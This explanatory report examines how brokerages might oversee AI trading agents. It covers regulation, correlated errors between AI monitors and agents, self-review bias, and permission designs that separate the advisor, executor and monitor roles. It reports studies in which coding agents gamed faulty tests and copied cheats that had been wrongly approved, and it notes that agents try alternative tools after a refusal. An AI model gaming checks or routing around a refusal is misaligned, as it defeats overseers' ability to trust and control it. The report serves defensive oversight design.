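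FINRA's warnings apply only loosely to this arrangement. In its annual oversight report for 2026, FINRA (2025) warns about agents that act without human approval, exceed their authority, mishandle sensitive data, or reason in so many steps that nobody can trace the outcome. It adds that general-purpose agents may lack industry knowledge, and that badly designed rewards may lead an agent to pursue something that hurts investors. It suggests that brokers track what agents do, limit their behaviour and decide where a human should be involved. The report creates no new legal requirements, and its suggestions suit a firm that runs its own agent much better than one whose customers bring their own.

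### Who has to register?

On 23 June 2026 seven Democratic members of the House of Representatives, led by Bill Foster, sent the SEC's chairman 13 questions about trading by AI agents. In the seventh, they asked when an agent or its developer would have to register as a broker, a dealer, an investment adviser or someone associated with one. They also asked whether a customer's use of an outside agent reduces the broker's obligations, what liability developers have, and whether the SEC needs new powers from Congress. They requested written answers by 31 July, but the SEC does not appear to have published any.

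Existing law gives some guidance on the seventh question. An agent is software, so the company or person behind it would have to register. A developer that charges a subscription receives compensation, and an agent that tells a customer to move $10,000 from one fund to another is advising on securities. The developer could reply that its business is selling a general tool, which may also plan holidays and write code, and not giving investment advice.

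The developer might also compare itself to a publisher. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court held that the Advisers Act didn't cover a newsletter that gave every subscriber the same investment commentary. That comparison is weak for an agent that reads one customer's holdings and makes a recommendation for her alone. The developer has a stronger argument that it isn't a broker, which is someone in the business of carrying out securities trades for others, because Robinhood carries out the trades and the developer may earn nothing from them. That argument would weaken if the developer took a fee per trade.

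The customer might also have built the agent herself from an open model. She would then be advising only herself, and nobody would have to register as her investment adviser.

If the SEC decided that developers must register whenever their agents give personal investment advice, it would be applying a function-based rule as its supporters intend. But a developer with hundreds of millions of users can't easily tell which conversations have turned into investment advice, and it might respond by making its model refuse all questions about money. A narrower rule could cover only developers that market an agent for trading or connect it to a brokerage account. That would miss some advice but be much easier to enforce.

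Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, reportedly offers an AI agent as a registered investment adviser. If so, a company has accepted the duties of care and loyalty for what the agent recommends, and a customer with a complaint knows whom to pursue. At Robinhood, by contrast, an agent may give personal advice without any registered firm accepting responsibility for it. Registration doesn't make the recommendations good, though, or provide an independent monitor.

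The House members also asked the SEC to revisit a 2023 proposal that would have required brokers and investment advisers to eliminate or neutralise conflicts of interest in the technology they use with investors, not just disclose them. The SEC withdrew it in June 2025. Critics had complained that it covered too much ordinary software. The coin experiment suggests that disclosure alone may not be enough, but the proposal applied only to registered firms, so it wouldn't have covered an outside developer.

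### The Mills Review and the UK perimeter

The UK has examined these questions more systematically. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British financial firms treat their customers, asked one of its executive directors, Sheldon Mills, to study how AI could change retail finance by 2030 and beyond. His report, *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026), was published in July and draws on 140 written submissions and a consumer survey. He concludes that the current framework is sound but will come under strain as people delegate more to AI.

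The review describes five roles that a human can have as an AI system becomes more autonomous, and rates how well each set of rules works. The table simplifies its ratings for two of them. The perimeter is the legal boundary between activities that need the FCA's authorisation and those that don't. The Senior Managers Regime makes named individuals answerable for their areas of a firm's business.

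| Human's role | What the AI does | Perimeter | Senior Managers Regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Helps with a task on request | Works | Works |
| Collaborator | Plans and acts with the human | More complex | Works |
| Consultant | Recommends, and the human decides | Pressure emerging | Works |
| Approver | Prepares actions for the human to authorise | Under pressure | More complex |
| Observer | Acts within set limits while the human watches | Possible mismatch | Under pressure |

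On these ratings, the perimeter, a function-based rule, runs into trouble two steps earlier than the Senior Managers Regime, which is closer to an entity-based rule. A plausible reason is that a named manager remains responsible for a trade however her firm's software produced it, whereas applying the perimeter requires deciding whether a conversation counts as advice. But the ratings are forecasts based on judgement and consultation, and the Senior Managers Regime looks strong partly because it applies only to firms already inside the perimeter.

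The saver's agent moves between levels of autonomy. The saver is an approver at 09:10, when she authorises the move, and an observer at 09:12, when the agent cancels an order by itself. The 21:00 report doesn't fit the scale well. At the most autonomous level the human is supposed to monitor the outcome, but the saver's main source of information is a report by the agent she is monitoring. Mills also doubts that consent given once is enough for a system that then makes thousands of small decisions.

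Mills considers the activity-based approach to the regulatory perimeter "broadly sound". General-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini strain this approach because they can shape a person's financial decisions without clearly carrying out a regulated activity. About 26% of respondents to the review's survey trusted such tools for financial advice. Regulated firms complain that the rules stop them from offering support as personal as an unregulated chatbot's.

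Mills also warns that developers may start to earn money from referrals or paid placement. The analyst studies are most relevant here, because a chatbot that recommends a savings account while its developer takes a fee from the bank has the same kind of conflict as an analyst whose employer sold the shares. Dealing with that conflict among regulated banks in the United States took years of data and a $1.4 billion settlement. A developer outside the FCA's perimeter would not even have to follow its rules on conflicts of interest, although general consumer law might still help.

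Mills's first recommendation was therefore a review of general-purpose AI outside the perimeter, to be finished within three to six months. It would examine how people use these tools to manage money, what harm might follow, and how the existing tests for advice apply to a conversation. The FCA would then choose between changing its guidance, asking the government to move the perimeter, and changing nothing. If harm did emerge, Mills suggests that the FCA address specific activities first, using powers that don't require a developer to become a fully authorised firm.

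The six months end on 6 January 2027, and the FCA does not appear to have published the perimeter review yet. In October it said it was including six of Mills's seven recommendations in its current work, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026). It regards general-purpose chatbots as outside its remit, but thinks that tools built to give financial advice would probably fall within it. For now it has asked AI providers to add clear and consistent disclaimers. Sara Woodroffe, its head of consumer investments, said the same month that the FCA would not push for new legislation on AI, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026). Because the Treasury defines the perimeter, her statement seems to make one of the three outcomes less likely even before the review is published.

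Fatchett (2026), in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, disputes the FCA's position that, under present law, people who use general-purpose AI are not receiving regulated advice. Like the EU AI Act's test of intended purpose, the FCA's distinction lets developers know in advance how their products will be classified, but customers may not know the classification. EconoTimes reports that in an FCA survey of people aged 18 to 40 who invested or were considering it, 44% of the younger respondents wrongly believed that financial information from AI was regulated. In a larger survey, only 40% understood that they would have no formal route for redress after following investment advice from a general-purpose tool.

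Disclaimers could correct some of those mistakes, but they wouldn't give anyone a right to compensation. On the FCA's current view, a British saver who asks a general chatbot which bond fund to buy has less protection than one who asks an agent built for investment advice, even if both systems run on the same model and recommend the same fund.

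## Can an AI system check its own work or that of a copy?

The brokerage in the retirement example could have a second AI system write the 21:00 report instead of the trading agent. The case for separating the roles assumes that the second system makes different mistakes from the first. Researchers have measured how often AI systems fail together, and the results depend on how closely the systems are related and on what the second one has to check.

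### How often both fail

Suppose the agent gets a share p of its trades wrong. The monitor has blind spots covering a share q of trades, meaning that it would pass a mistake there if the agent made one. The share of trades on which the agent errs and the monitor passes the error is:

pq + r√(p(1−p)q(1−q))

The first part, pq, is the whole answer if the two kinds of failure are unrelated. If p and q are both 5%, pq is 0.25%. The second part adds the failures that coincide for a reason, such as a misunderstanding that both systems share. The correlation between the two kinds of failure, r, is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always fall on the same trades. p(1−p) and q(1−q) are variances, which measure how much each kind of failure varies from trade to trade. Multiplying r by the square root of their product converts it into a share of trades.

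The table applies the formula to 10,000 trades with p and q both at 5%, so that the agent gets 500 trades wrong.

| Correlation (r) | Wrong trades that pass | Share of all trades | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 0.25% | 95% |
| 0.2 | 120 | 1.2% | 76% |
| 0.6 | 310 | 3.1% | 38% |
| 1 | 500 | 5% | 0% |

At a correlation of 0.6, a monitor with blind spots on only one trade in 20 still misses most of the agent's errors, because the errors cluster in those blind spots.

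A more skilled monitor helps even if its mistakes resemble the agent's. If it would miss an error on only 1% of trades, no more than 1% can go wrong unnoticed, whatever the correlation. The formula doesn't count the good trades that a monitor wrongly stops, and it covers only two systems. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) points out that with three or more, the correlations between pairs don't determine how often all of them fail at once. On one set of maths problems, all the models failed on the same 5.2% of questions, about 2.5 times the share estimated from correlations.

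In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) estimate r for leading models. They asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses in 400 pairs where the right choice was known. The models were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The formula gives a similar ratio. Two judges that are each wrong on 8% of pairs would both be wrong on 0.64% of pairs if independent, and on about 4.8% at a correlation of 0.56.

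The 0.56 figure is a correlation between two judges, whereas the brokerage needs to know how often a monitor misses an acting agent's errors. The two are probably related, since a model that can't tell a good bond fund from a bad one is likely to make bad recommendations and to approve bad ones. But 0.56 is only a rough guide to r for a trading agent.

### Do models favour their own output?

Early research looked at models' bias in favour of their own text. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found a link between self-preference, where a model rates its own output above text from people or other models, and self-recognition, where it can tell which text is its own. They used "self" in an empirical sense, without claiming that a model has any notion of itself.

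A model may also rate its own answers highly because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) separated cases where a model preferred its own better answer from cases where it preferred its own worse one. Much of the self-preference in capable models was justified. The harmful kind, preferring a worse answer, persisted on tasks the model itself did badly, and stronger models showed more of it when they erred. A monitor matters most in these cases. Long reasoning before the judgement reduced harmful self-preference.

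*CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety in language models, used several leading models as judges but found no strong tendency for them to grade their own model families more leniently. A monitor without this bias can still miss the agent's errors if it has the same gaps in its knowledge or misreads the same document.

### The same instance

The retirement agent reviews its trades in the same session in which it placed them. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested this arrangement with ten models. Each model wrote a piece of code or took an action, then rated it either in the same conversation or in a new one with no indication of who had produced the work.

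Models rated the same work as safer and more correct when they had just produced it. In one test, the models rated fixes to real software problems. In a new conversation, a working fix got a higher rating than a faulty one in about 99% of comparisons. In the original conversation, that share fell to 89% when the model rated its fix in the same reply and to 92% when it did so in the next reply. In another test, a model was five times as likely to approve code containing a security flaw that someone had tricked it into writing.

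Telling the model that it had written the code made little difference if the review happened in a new conversation. Extra reasoning didn't reliably remove the bias either. Developers could easily miss the bias because it often shrank or disappeared when they tested the monitor on another model's work. A brokerage that tested its agent's self-review on old trades by human brokers could therefore get a reassuring result that wouldn't hold when the agent reviewed its own trades.

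The tests were short and fairly simple, so they don't show how large the bias would be after a long day of trading. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) found a smaller difference. Reviewers looked for 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code and writing. One review in the original session did about as well as one in a fresh session, but a second review in the original session did clearly worse than a fresh one. Asking the same instance to look again may therefore not help.

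### A fresh instance of the same model

Starting a new instance removes the old conversation but leaves the model's knowledge and habits unchanged. Removing the conversation is sometimes enough to make a model's review of its own work useful. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 116 programming problems of medium or high difficulty to GPT-5.5, and 71.6% of its programs passed the tests. A second instance then reviewed each program without running it and could rewrite it. The pass rate rose to 84.5%, with 21 programs repaired and six broken. Claude Opus 4.7 started at 91.4% and did not improve with the same kind of review, because its second instance repaired three programs and broke three.

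Results were much worse for medical images. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), Jin, Zhao and colleagues had six small models answer questions about scans and other images, then asked a fresh instance of each model whether the answer was right. The fresh instances accepted an average of 71% of the wrong answers. For all six, the odds of accepting an error were between 2.3 and 8.5 times as high when it came from their own model rather than another, even though they weren't told which model had produced the answer. At those odds, a model that accepted half of another model's wrong answers would accept between 70% and 90% of its own.

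When the models used these verdicts to revise their answers over five rounds, they corrected no more than 6% of the initially wrong answers. These models are far smaller than the leading ones, and a scan reading is unusually hard to check because the reviewer has to find the same faint detail again. The leading models in the code studies had an easier task because everything they needed was in the text.

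*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked small models for rough estimates of unknown quantities. The errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for answers from two different models. So a fresh instance repeated most of the first one's error, and a different model repeated a good deal of it. This comparison helps to separate the effect of sharing a model from the difficulty of the task.

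### Another model from the same developer

A brokerage might choose a larger or newer model from its existing supplier as the monitor. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) compared this arrangement with others in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, using 37 openly available models. They measured how much accuracy improved when they kept only the answers a checker accepted. If a model is right 60% of the time and 75% of its accepted answers are right, for example, the gain is 15 percentage points. Models gained least from checking their own answers, slightly more from checks by other sizes of the same model, and most from checks by a different family of models.

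Models from different families can come from the same company, as with Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, which the study counted as separate families. Similarity between models seems to matter more than which company made them. The more alike two models' answers were, the more often one accepted the other's mistakes.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with nine judges and 39 models. They measured how much more two models agreed than their accuracy alone would produce. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after controlling for accuracy. For instance, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model right 71% of the time and a large Llama model right 67% of the time. But on a multiple-choice version of the same questions, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

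Among the newest models, sharing a developer seems to matter less. Hossain and colleagues also tested three of Google's Gemini models, whose errors had an average correlation of 0.40. The average for leading models from different companies, including Gemini, was 0.42. The study of numerical estimates also found no clear extra correlation within families. A second model from the same developer may therefore be a reasonable monitor if it differs enough from the first, but the brokerage would have to test the pair.

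### A model from another developer

Using another company's model as the checker removes some shared errors but leaves many. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of 71 models, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random guessing would have produced the same wrong answer a third of the time. Models from the same company agreed somewhat more often. The errors of more accurate models were also more alike, even across companies.

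People working independently make the same mistakes too. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers independently write the same missile-defence program, and the programs failed on the same tests far more often than chance would predict. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). At least two of the 48 programs failed on the same test in 429 of a million cases, against about 115 expected if their failures were independent. Many of the faulty programs, including some by agents from different companies, drew the wrong kind of circle around three points.

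AI models may still be more alike than people are. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, while the paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. These were older models, and a forecast is harder to check than a trade, but the gap supports the worry that replacing human reviewers with AI ones makes reviewers' errors more alike.

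Mixing models helps. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues had twelve models write programs for 224 problems, then combined five programs at a time by majority vote. Voting achieved 24% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed when the programs came from a single model, and 44% when they came from a mix of models. In the repeat of the 1986 experiment, voting among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million cases, mainly by outvoting a few very bad programs.

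The other developer's model also has to be good at reviewing. When Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed GPT-5.5's programs, the pass rate rose from 71.6% to 89.7%, slightly higher than when GPT-5.5 reviewed its own. But when GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's programs, the pass rate fell from 91.4% to 82.8%, because it fixed three programs and broke 13. The reviewers could rewrite the code. A monitor that could only object would have done less damage, although someone would still have had to deal with its false alarms.

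In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), Song found a possible advantage in pairing a fresh instance of the original model with a model from another developer. Together they found 56.7% of the planted errors, while two fresh instances of the original found 42.7%. However, the pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the outside model alone, so the improvement may have come from that model's skill rather than from its being different from the original. Song also excluded one set of earlier results because its origin was doubtful, and could not verify the remaining reviews by the original model.

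A weaker monitor with different blind spots can be as useful as a strong one with the same blind spots. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, small open models were wrong about 34% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of the leading models. According to the formula, if an agent errs on 8% of cases, a small monitor would miss errors in about 3.6% of all cases, compared with 4.8% for a leading model whose errors have a correlation of 0.56 with the agent's. However, the small monitor would also object to about a third of the good work, and no brokerage would tolerate that on every trade.

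Adding monitors gives diminishing returns. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine models carried about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often went to a wrong answer that several models shared.

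### When agents see one another's work

In the cases above, the agent and the monitor made similar mistakes because of their training or the task. Agents can also pick up bad behaviour from each other. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and recorded the design and predictions of each experiment in advance.

Each agent had a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test and told the agent to report a task it couldn't complete. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test or report the problem. Only 7% of agents working alone cheated by forcing the test to pass.

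Other agents worked in teams that shared a record of earlier submissions. An automatic check marked code as accepted if it passed the visible tests, even if it cheated. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. One wrong approval by the monitor could therefore lead to many more violations, and the formula for two systems doesn't account for this.

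In one experiment, a separate instance of the same model reviewed the code in place of the automatic check. It approved only one of 172 cheats, so a copy can be a very good monitor when the violation is obvious. But the rejected cheats stayed in the shared record, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw them cheated anyway. Vaid did not test whether deleting rejected work would prevent this.

Correcting a wrong approval later helped only partly. Adding a note to the record saying that an audit had reversed the approval cut cheating from 96% to 68%. A warning from an honest teammate worked much better if nobody had approved the cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when it was marked as accepted.

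Handing the work to a new instance reduced the effect. Of the agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation. When a new instance took over with only the first one's notes, 39% cheated, not far above the 32% among agents that had seen no cheat on their first problem.

Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, but results differed widely between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This doesn't show that one company's models are always safer. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found that cheating spread from small open models to stronger commercial ones. According to Vaid, an earlier Claude model in that study copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

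Every task in Vaid's experiments was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, so trading agents may behave differently. But a brokerage that lets its agents learn from a shared log of approved trades has a similar arrangement, and the agents could copy even one unsuitable trade that the monitor wrongly approved.

### What a copy can usefully check

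Some answers are much easier to check than to find. A completed Sudoku is quick to check, but checking a fact from memory requires the same knowledge as recalling it. Lu and colleagues found that checking helped most with logic and mathematics and least with factual knowledge. The strongest models gained little from a separate check of their own answers, possibly because they already checked while working. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the answers from one family of models.

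The question the checker is asked also matters. Jin and colleagues first had a fresh instance answer the medical question again without seeing the original answer, but it made the same or a compatible error 79% of the time. They then hid both the original answer and an alternative from the instance, and asked it for one specific observation that would distinguish between them. This overturned 24% of the wrong answers that the models had accepted and 12% of the right ones. A more developed version reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by 14.6 percentage points compared with the best method that only hid the original answer.

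The saver's brokerage could use the same technique. Without seeing the agent's log, a fresh instance could open her current file and report the share of stocks in her plan. A fixed rule could then compare that number with the 50% the agent used. This would catch the agent's use of an out-of-date plan even if both instances ran on the same model, because finding a number in the right document takes little judgement.

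It is much harder to check whether the bond fund suits her, because no single number can show that. A copy of the agent would probably weigh her age, savings and other needs much as the agent did, and another company's model might too. The brokerage could measure whether each proposed monitor shares the agent's mistakes by having people review a sample of the agent's recommendations and counting how many of the bad ones the monitor had approved.

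## Permission systems for an agent with several roles

A brokerage that has found a suitable monitor still has to stop the trading agent from doing the monitor's work. Telling the agent not to is a weak safeguard, because a language model can misread an instruction or lose track of it. A permission system gives firmer control because it is software outside the model that allows or refuses each use of a tool, such as placing an order or opening a file. Companies have long used such systems for their staff, and the standard designs include ways to separate conflicting roles.

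### Tying rights to a role

Under role-based access control, an administrator gives permissions to roles and assigns people to them. When an employee moves from trading to compliance, the administrator changes her role and doesn't have to revoke her old permissions one by one. *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control* (Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues, 2001) defines a role as a job function and a permission as approval to perform an operation on an object, such as adding a record to a file. People work in sessions, and in each session they can switch on only some of their roles.

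The proposal treats users as human for simplicity, although it notes that the concept could extend to autonomous agents. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) finds this extension difficult because role-based control assumes that code running under a role will behave as expected for that role, while an agent works out what the role involves as it goes. An ordinary trading program places only the kinds of order its programmers wrote into it, but an agent in the same role may find uses for its tools that nobody planned.

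Roles can also be too broad. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a customer support role, whose permissions should vary with the customer and the state of the request. Similarly, an executor role that permits trading would let the saver's agent trade anything in any account, even though the saver approved only one transfer between two funds. The brokerage therefore needs limits within each role as well as barriers between roles.

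### Static and dynamic separation

To keep roles apart, an administrator picks a set of conflicting roles, R, and a number, n, of at least 2. The choice of roles is up to the brokerage, as it is under NIST's AC-5. The two rules that Ferraiolo and colleagues define amount to the following, where the bars count the members of a set:

Static separation: |roles(u) ∩ R| < n for every user u

Dynamic separation: |active(s) ∩ R| < n for every session s

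Here roles(u) means all the roles a user holds, and active(s) the roles she has switched on in one session. With n = 2, the static rule stops anyone from holding two roles in R. The dynamic rule lets a user hold both but not use them in the same session. The proposal's example is a cashier who sometimes works as a supervisor and can then approve corrections to a cashier's open drawer. She must close her own drawer before she can switch roles.

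If R contains the advisor, executor and monitor roles and n is 3, the agent may hold any two of them, including executor and monitor, the most dangerous pair. If n is 2, an agent that recommends a trade can never place it. The brokerage would do better with two smaller sets, one containing advisor and monitor and the other executor and monitor, each with n = 2. One agent could then advise and trade, but it could not also monitor either activity.

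Dynamic separation is weaker for agents than for cashiers because the formal rule applies to each session separately, and an agent can easily open a second one. It could be an executor in one session and a monitor in the other without breaking the rule. It could also place a trade at 09:11, close that session and review the trade in a new one at 21:00.

A rule about items closes that gap. Simon and Zurko (1997), in *Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments*, consider static separation too rigid for real organisations, where people often have good reasons to fill two roles, and describe several looser rules. The object-based version is Nash and Poland's rule that a person may fill several roles but may not act twice on the same item. That would be awkward for the retirement agent, because it could not cancel an order it had placed. Their history-based version allows repeated actions,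 but nobody may complete a whole task on one item:

History-based separation: done(u, o) ⊉ T for every user u and item o

T is the set of actions that make up the task, and done(u, o) is the set of actions user u has already performed on item o. The rule requires that done(u, o) never contain all of T, so what the agent may do depends on how the brokerage defines the task. If T consists of recommending, placing and checking a trade, the agent may place a trade and check it as long as someone else recommended it. If T consists only of placing and checking, the agent may cancel an order it placed but may not check it. To apply the rule, the software has to record who did what to which item.

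### What the agent has already read

A person's history can also limit what she may read. In 1989 Brewer and Nash, in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy*, set out a model for analysts whose firm advises competing companies. All the files about one company form a dataset, and the datasets of competing companies form a conflict class. An analyst may start with any company she likes. Once she has read Oil Company A's files, she may still read Bank A's but not Oil Company B's. In the model, a person may read object r only if the following holds for every object c that she has already read:

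class(c) ≠ class(r) or dataset(c) = dataset(r)

Nobody can read more than one dataset in each class, so a firm that covers five competing car makers needs at least five analysts.

A second rule restricts writing. Without it, an analyst could copy Oil Company A's plans into Bank A's file, where a colleague who advises Oil Company B could read them. She may therefore write to a company's dataset only if she cannot read identifiable information about any other company. Kessler (1992), in *On the Chinese Wall Model*, points out that this very strict rule lets a person get write access to only one object, and only early on. The paper proposes a more flexible version.

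The saver's brokerage could apply the reading rule to its own sales plans by putting them in the same conflict class as its clients' files. An agent that had read how much of the bond fund the firm wanted to sell would then be barred from advising the saver. The brokerage could also use the rule to stop any instance that had read the trading agent's reasoning from reviewing the trade.

An agent's memory makes both rules harder to apply. *SAFE-Mem* (2026), a proposal for governing agent memory, describes agents that keep information across sessions and accumulate knowledge about the people they serve. Revoking an agent's access to a file doesn't remove what the agent has stored from it. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that an outdated policy can still guide an agent's actions after the agent has lost access to the source. The saver's agent failed in a similar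 way when it kept using last year's plan.

Software can clear an agent's memory, which a firm can't do to an analyst. But *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) notes that if a system erases its record of what an agent has accessed and leaves the agent's working context in place, it may miss violations. The paper's design, SEAgent, clears both after each round of work. If the agent later retrieves something from long-term memory, SEAgent treats that as a new reading of the original material.

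Brewer and Nash insisted that their rule apply to the human user and not to each program she runs, because otherwise she could read one competitor's files through one program and another competitor's through a second. For an agent, the question is whether a new instance counts as a new analyst. If it shares no memory with the old instance, it counts as new with respect to information, but not with respect to errors that both learned in training.

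### The retirement agent's permissions

In the arrangement below, one agent holds the advisor and executor roles but uses them in separate sessions. A model from another developer acts as monitor under its own identity, which can never hold the other two roles.

| Role | Tools | Data | Spending limit | Who approves | When the right lapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor | Read prices, send the saver a recommendation | Her current plan and holdings | $0 | Nobody, since she decides on the move | When she answers, or at market close |
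| Executor | Sell the stock fund, buy the bond fund, cancel its own orders | The approved move, live prices, the value of each fund's holdings | $10,000 of sales and $10,000 of purchases | The saver for each move, nobody for a cancellation | When it has completed the move, or at market close |
| Monitor | Read the trade record, alert the compliance officer, pause trading | Her own file and the day's trades, but not the agent's memory | $0 | The compliance officer, before the report goes out | When the officer accepts the report |

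The last column would be impractical for most human staff. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) observes that Saltzer and Schroeder ideally wanted to limit permissions to each task in 1975, but companies assigned them by role because nobody could reissue employees' permissions whenever their work changed. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can work out the permissions when it assigns the work. An agent cannot misuse a permission it never received, however well it reasons. The software could still misread a vague task and grant too many permissions, but that risk is small here because the saver approves a specific amount and two named funds.

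### One trade, a change of role and a refusal

At 09:02 the agent opens a session as advisor, reads the saver's plan from her file and recommends the move. It can't place the order yet, because the advisor role has no trading tools.

She approves on her phone at 09:10. The brokerage's server records exactly what she approved, and the agent cannot edit that record. The system then ends the advisor session and opens an executor session, which receives the approved move but not the earlier conversation. Because the advisor assumed a normal price, the new session also allows the agent to buy the bond fund only at a price within 1% of the value of the fund's holdings.

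The trades then proceed as in the original log. When the price breaks the 1% condition at 09:12, the agent cancels its open $5,000 order and the system returns that amount to the agent's allowance. The agent buys the rest at 10:05, which completes the move, and its right to trade expires.

Suppose share prices then jump 4%, leaving the saver with $26,000 in stocks and $25,000 in bonds. The agent tries to sell $500 of the stock fund to restore the balance. The sale would fit her plan, but the system blocks it because she approved a different trade. The agent can return to the advisor role and recommend the sale to her.

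An agent that is refused permission to sell from the stock fund should not look for another way to make the sale. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study of software practitioners, notes that agents by design try alternative paths after a refusal. If the system blocked only the "sell" tool, the agent might get the same result from a "rebalance" tool. The system therefore needs to block any reduction in the stock fund, whichever tool the agent uses. It also needs to limit how many times the agent can keep trying after being refused. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the company's coding agent stops and turns to the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in one session.

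At 21:00 the agent cannot write the supervisory report, because its identity can never hold the monitor role. The other developer's model instead opens the saver's file, compares her plan with the trades and sends a draft report to the compliance officer. Jing's four-role design cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 98.3% to 7.7%, but it also refused 11.1% of harmless tasks.

### Whose rights the agent is using

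An agent that works for a person should not be able to do more than that person can. *Context Kubernetes* (Mouzouni, 2026) goes further and makes the agent's rights a strict subset of its user's, so the user can always do something the agent cannot. The saver might keep for herself the rights to withdraw money and change her plan. For any action both can take, the agent needs at least as much approval as she does.

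Under the subset rule, the saver cannot give her agent authority to supervise the brokerage's trades on the brokerage's behalf, because she does not have that authority herself. The monitor's rights must therefore come from the compliance officer, who is also the person it should report to.

Mouzouni's design sorts actions by the approval they need. An agent may read and draft freely, but needs a click from its user before it sends an internal message. Before it signs a contract or takes a financial action, the user must approve through a separate channel that the agent can neither read nor write, using a second proof of identity such as a fingerprint. Without that separation, a faulty agent might approve its own request. Mouzouni surveyed the public documentation of four large platforms, from Microsoft, Salesforce, Amazon and Google, and found that none met all these conditions. Microsoft's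 platform, for example, can request approval by email, but the reply returns to the agent's workflow as data the agent can read.

A rule against approving one's own work should also cover the documents an agent relies on. *ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026) describes a purchasing agent that approves a supplier under a risk limit the company had already revised, because its search found the old version. The paper's software lets agents use only published versions of a document and prevents the author of a version from approving it. In a test with 30 questions and outdated documents mixed in, answers based on approved versions passed 97% of the time, compared with 90–93% for ordinary keyword search. The system controls what agents read and leaves what they may do to other software. *L3M* applies a similar rule to actions by preventing the agent that prepares a letter from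 delivering it.

All of these checks depend on correct labels. In Mouzouni's first test, the software that imported files gave them the wrong role labels. A sales agent then received personnel and finance documents in response to most of its queries, even though every permission check passed. The test used a prototype with eight invented documents, but the same fault could occur in a system of any size. If someone at the brokerage files the saver's old plan as "current", the monitor will check her trades against the wrong plan, even though its permissions are correct.

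### Delegating to sub-agents

Agents often hand part of a task to other agents. The usual precaution is to give each sub-agent only rights that its parent has and its task requires. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends limiting each right to a particular object and call, and having it expire after a set time. Permission to use an email service, for instance, is too broad for a sub-agent that only has to send one message.

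If a sub-agent can receive only rights that its parent holds, the executor can't create its own monitor, because it has no monitoring rights to pass on. This rule doesn't protect the spending limit. If an executor with a $10,000 limit gives two sub-agents the same limit, neither has more than its parent, but together they can spend $20,000. The system has to divide the allowance between them instead of copying it.

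Rights granted separately can also be harmful in combination. One sub-agent might be allowed to read the saver's holdings and another to send email outside the firm. Neither can leak her data alone, but together they can if the first passes a message to the second. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) therefore maps which agents can influence one another, through direct communication or shared resources, and looks for groups whose combined influence exceeds a limit set by the organisation. The map also helps enforce the Brewer and Nash rule, because a sub-agent that receives a summary of a file has in effect read the file.

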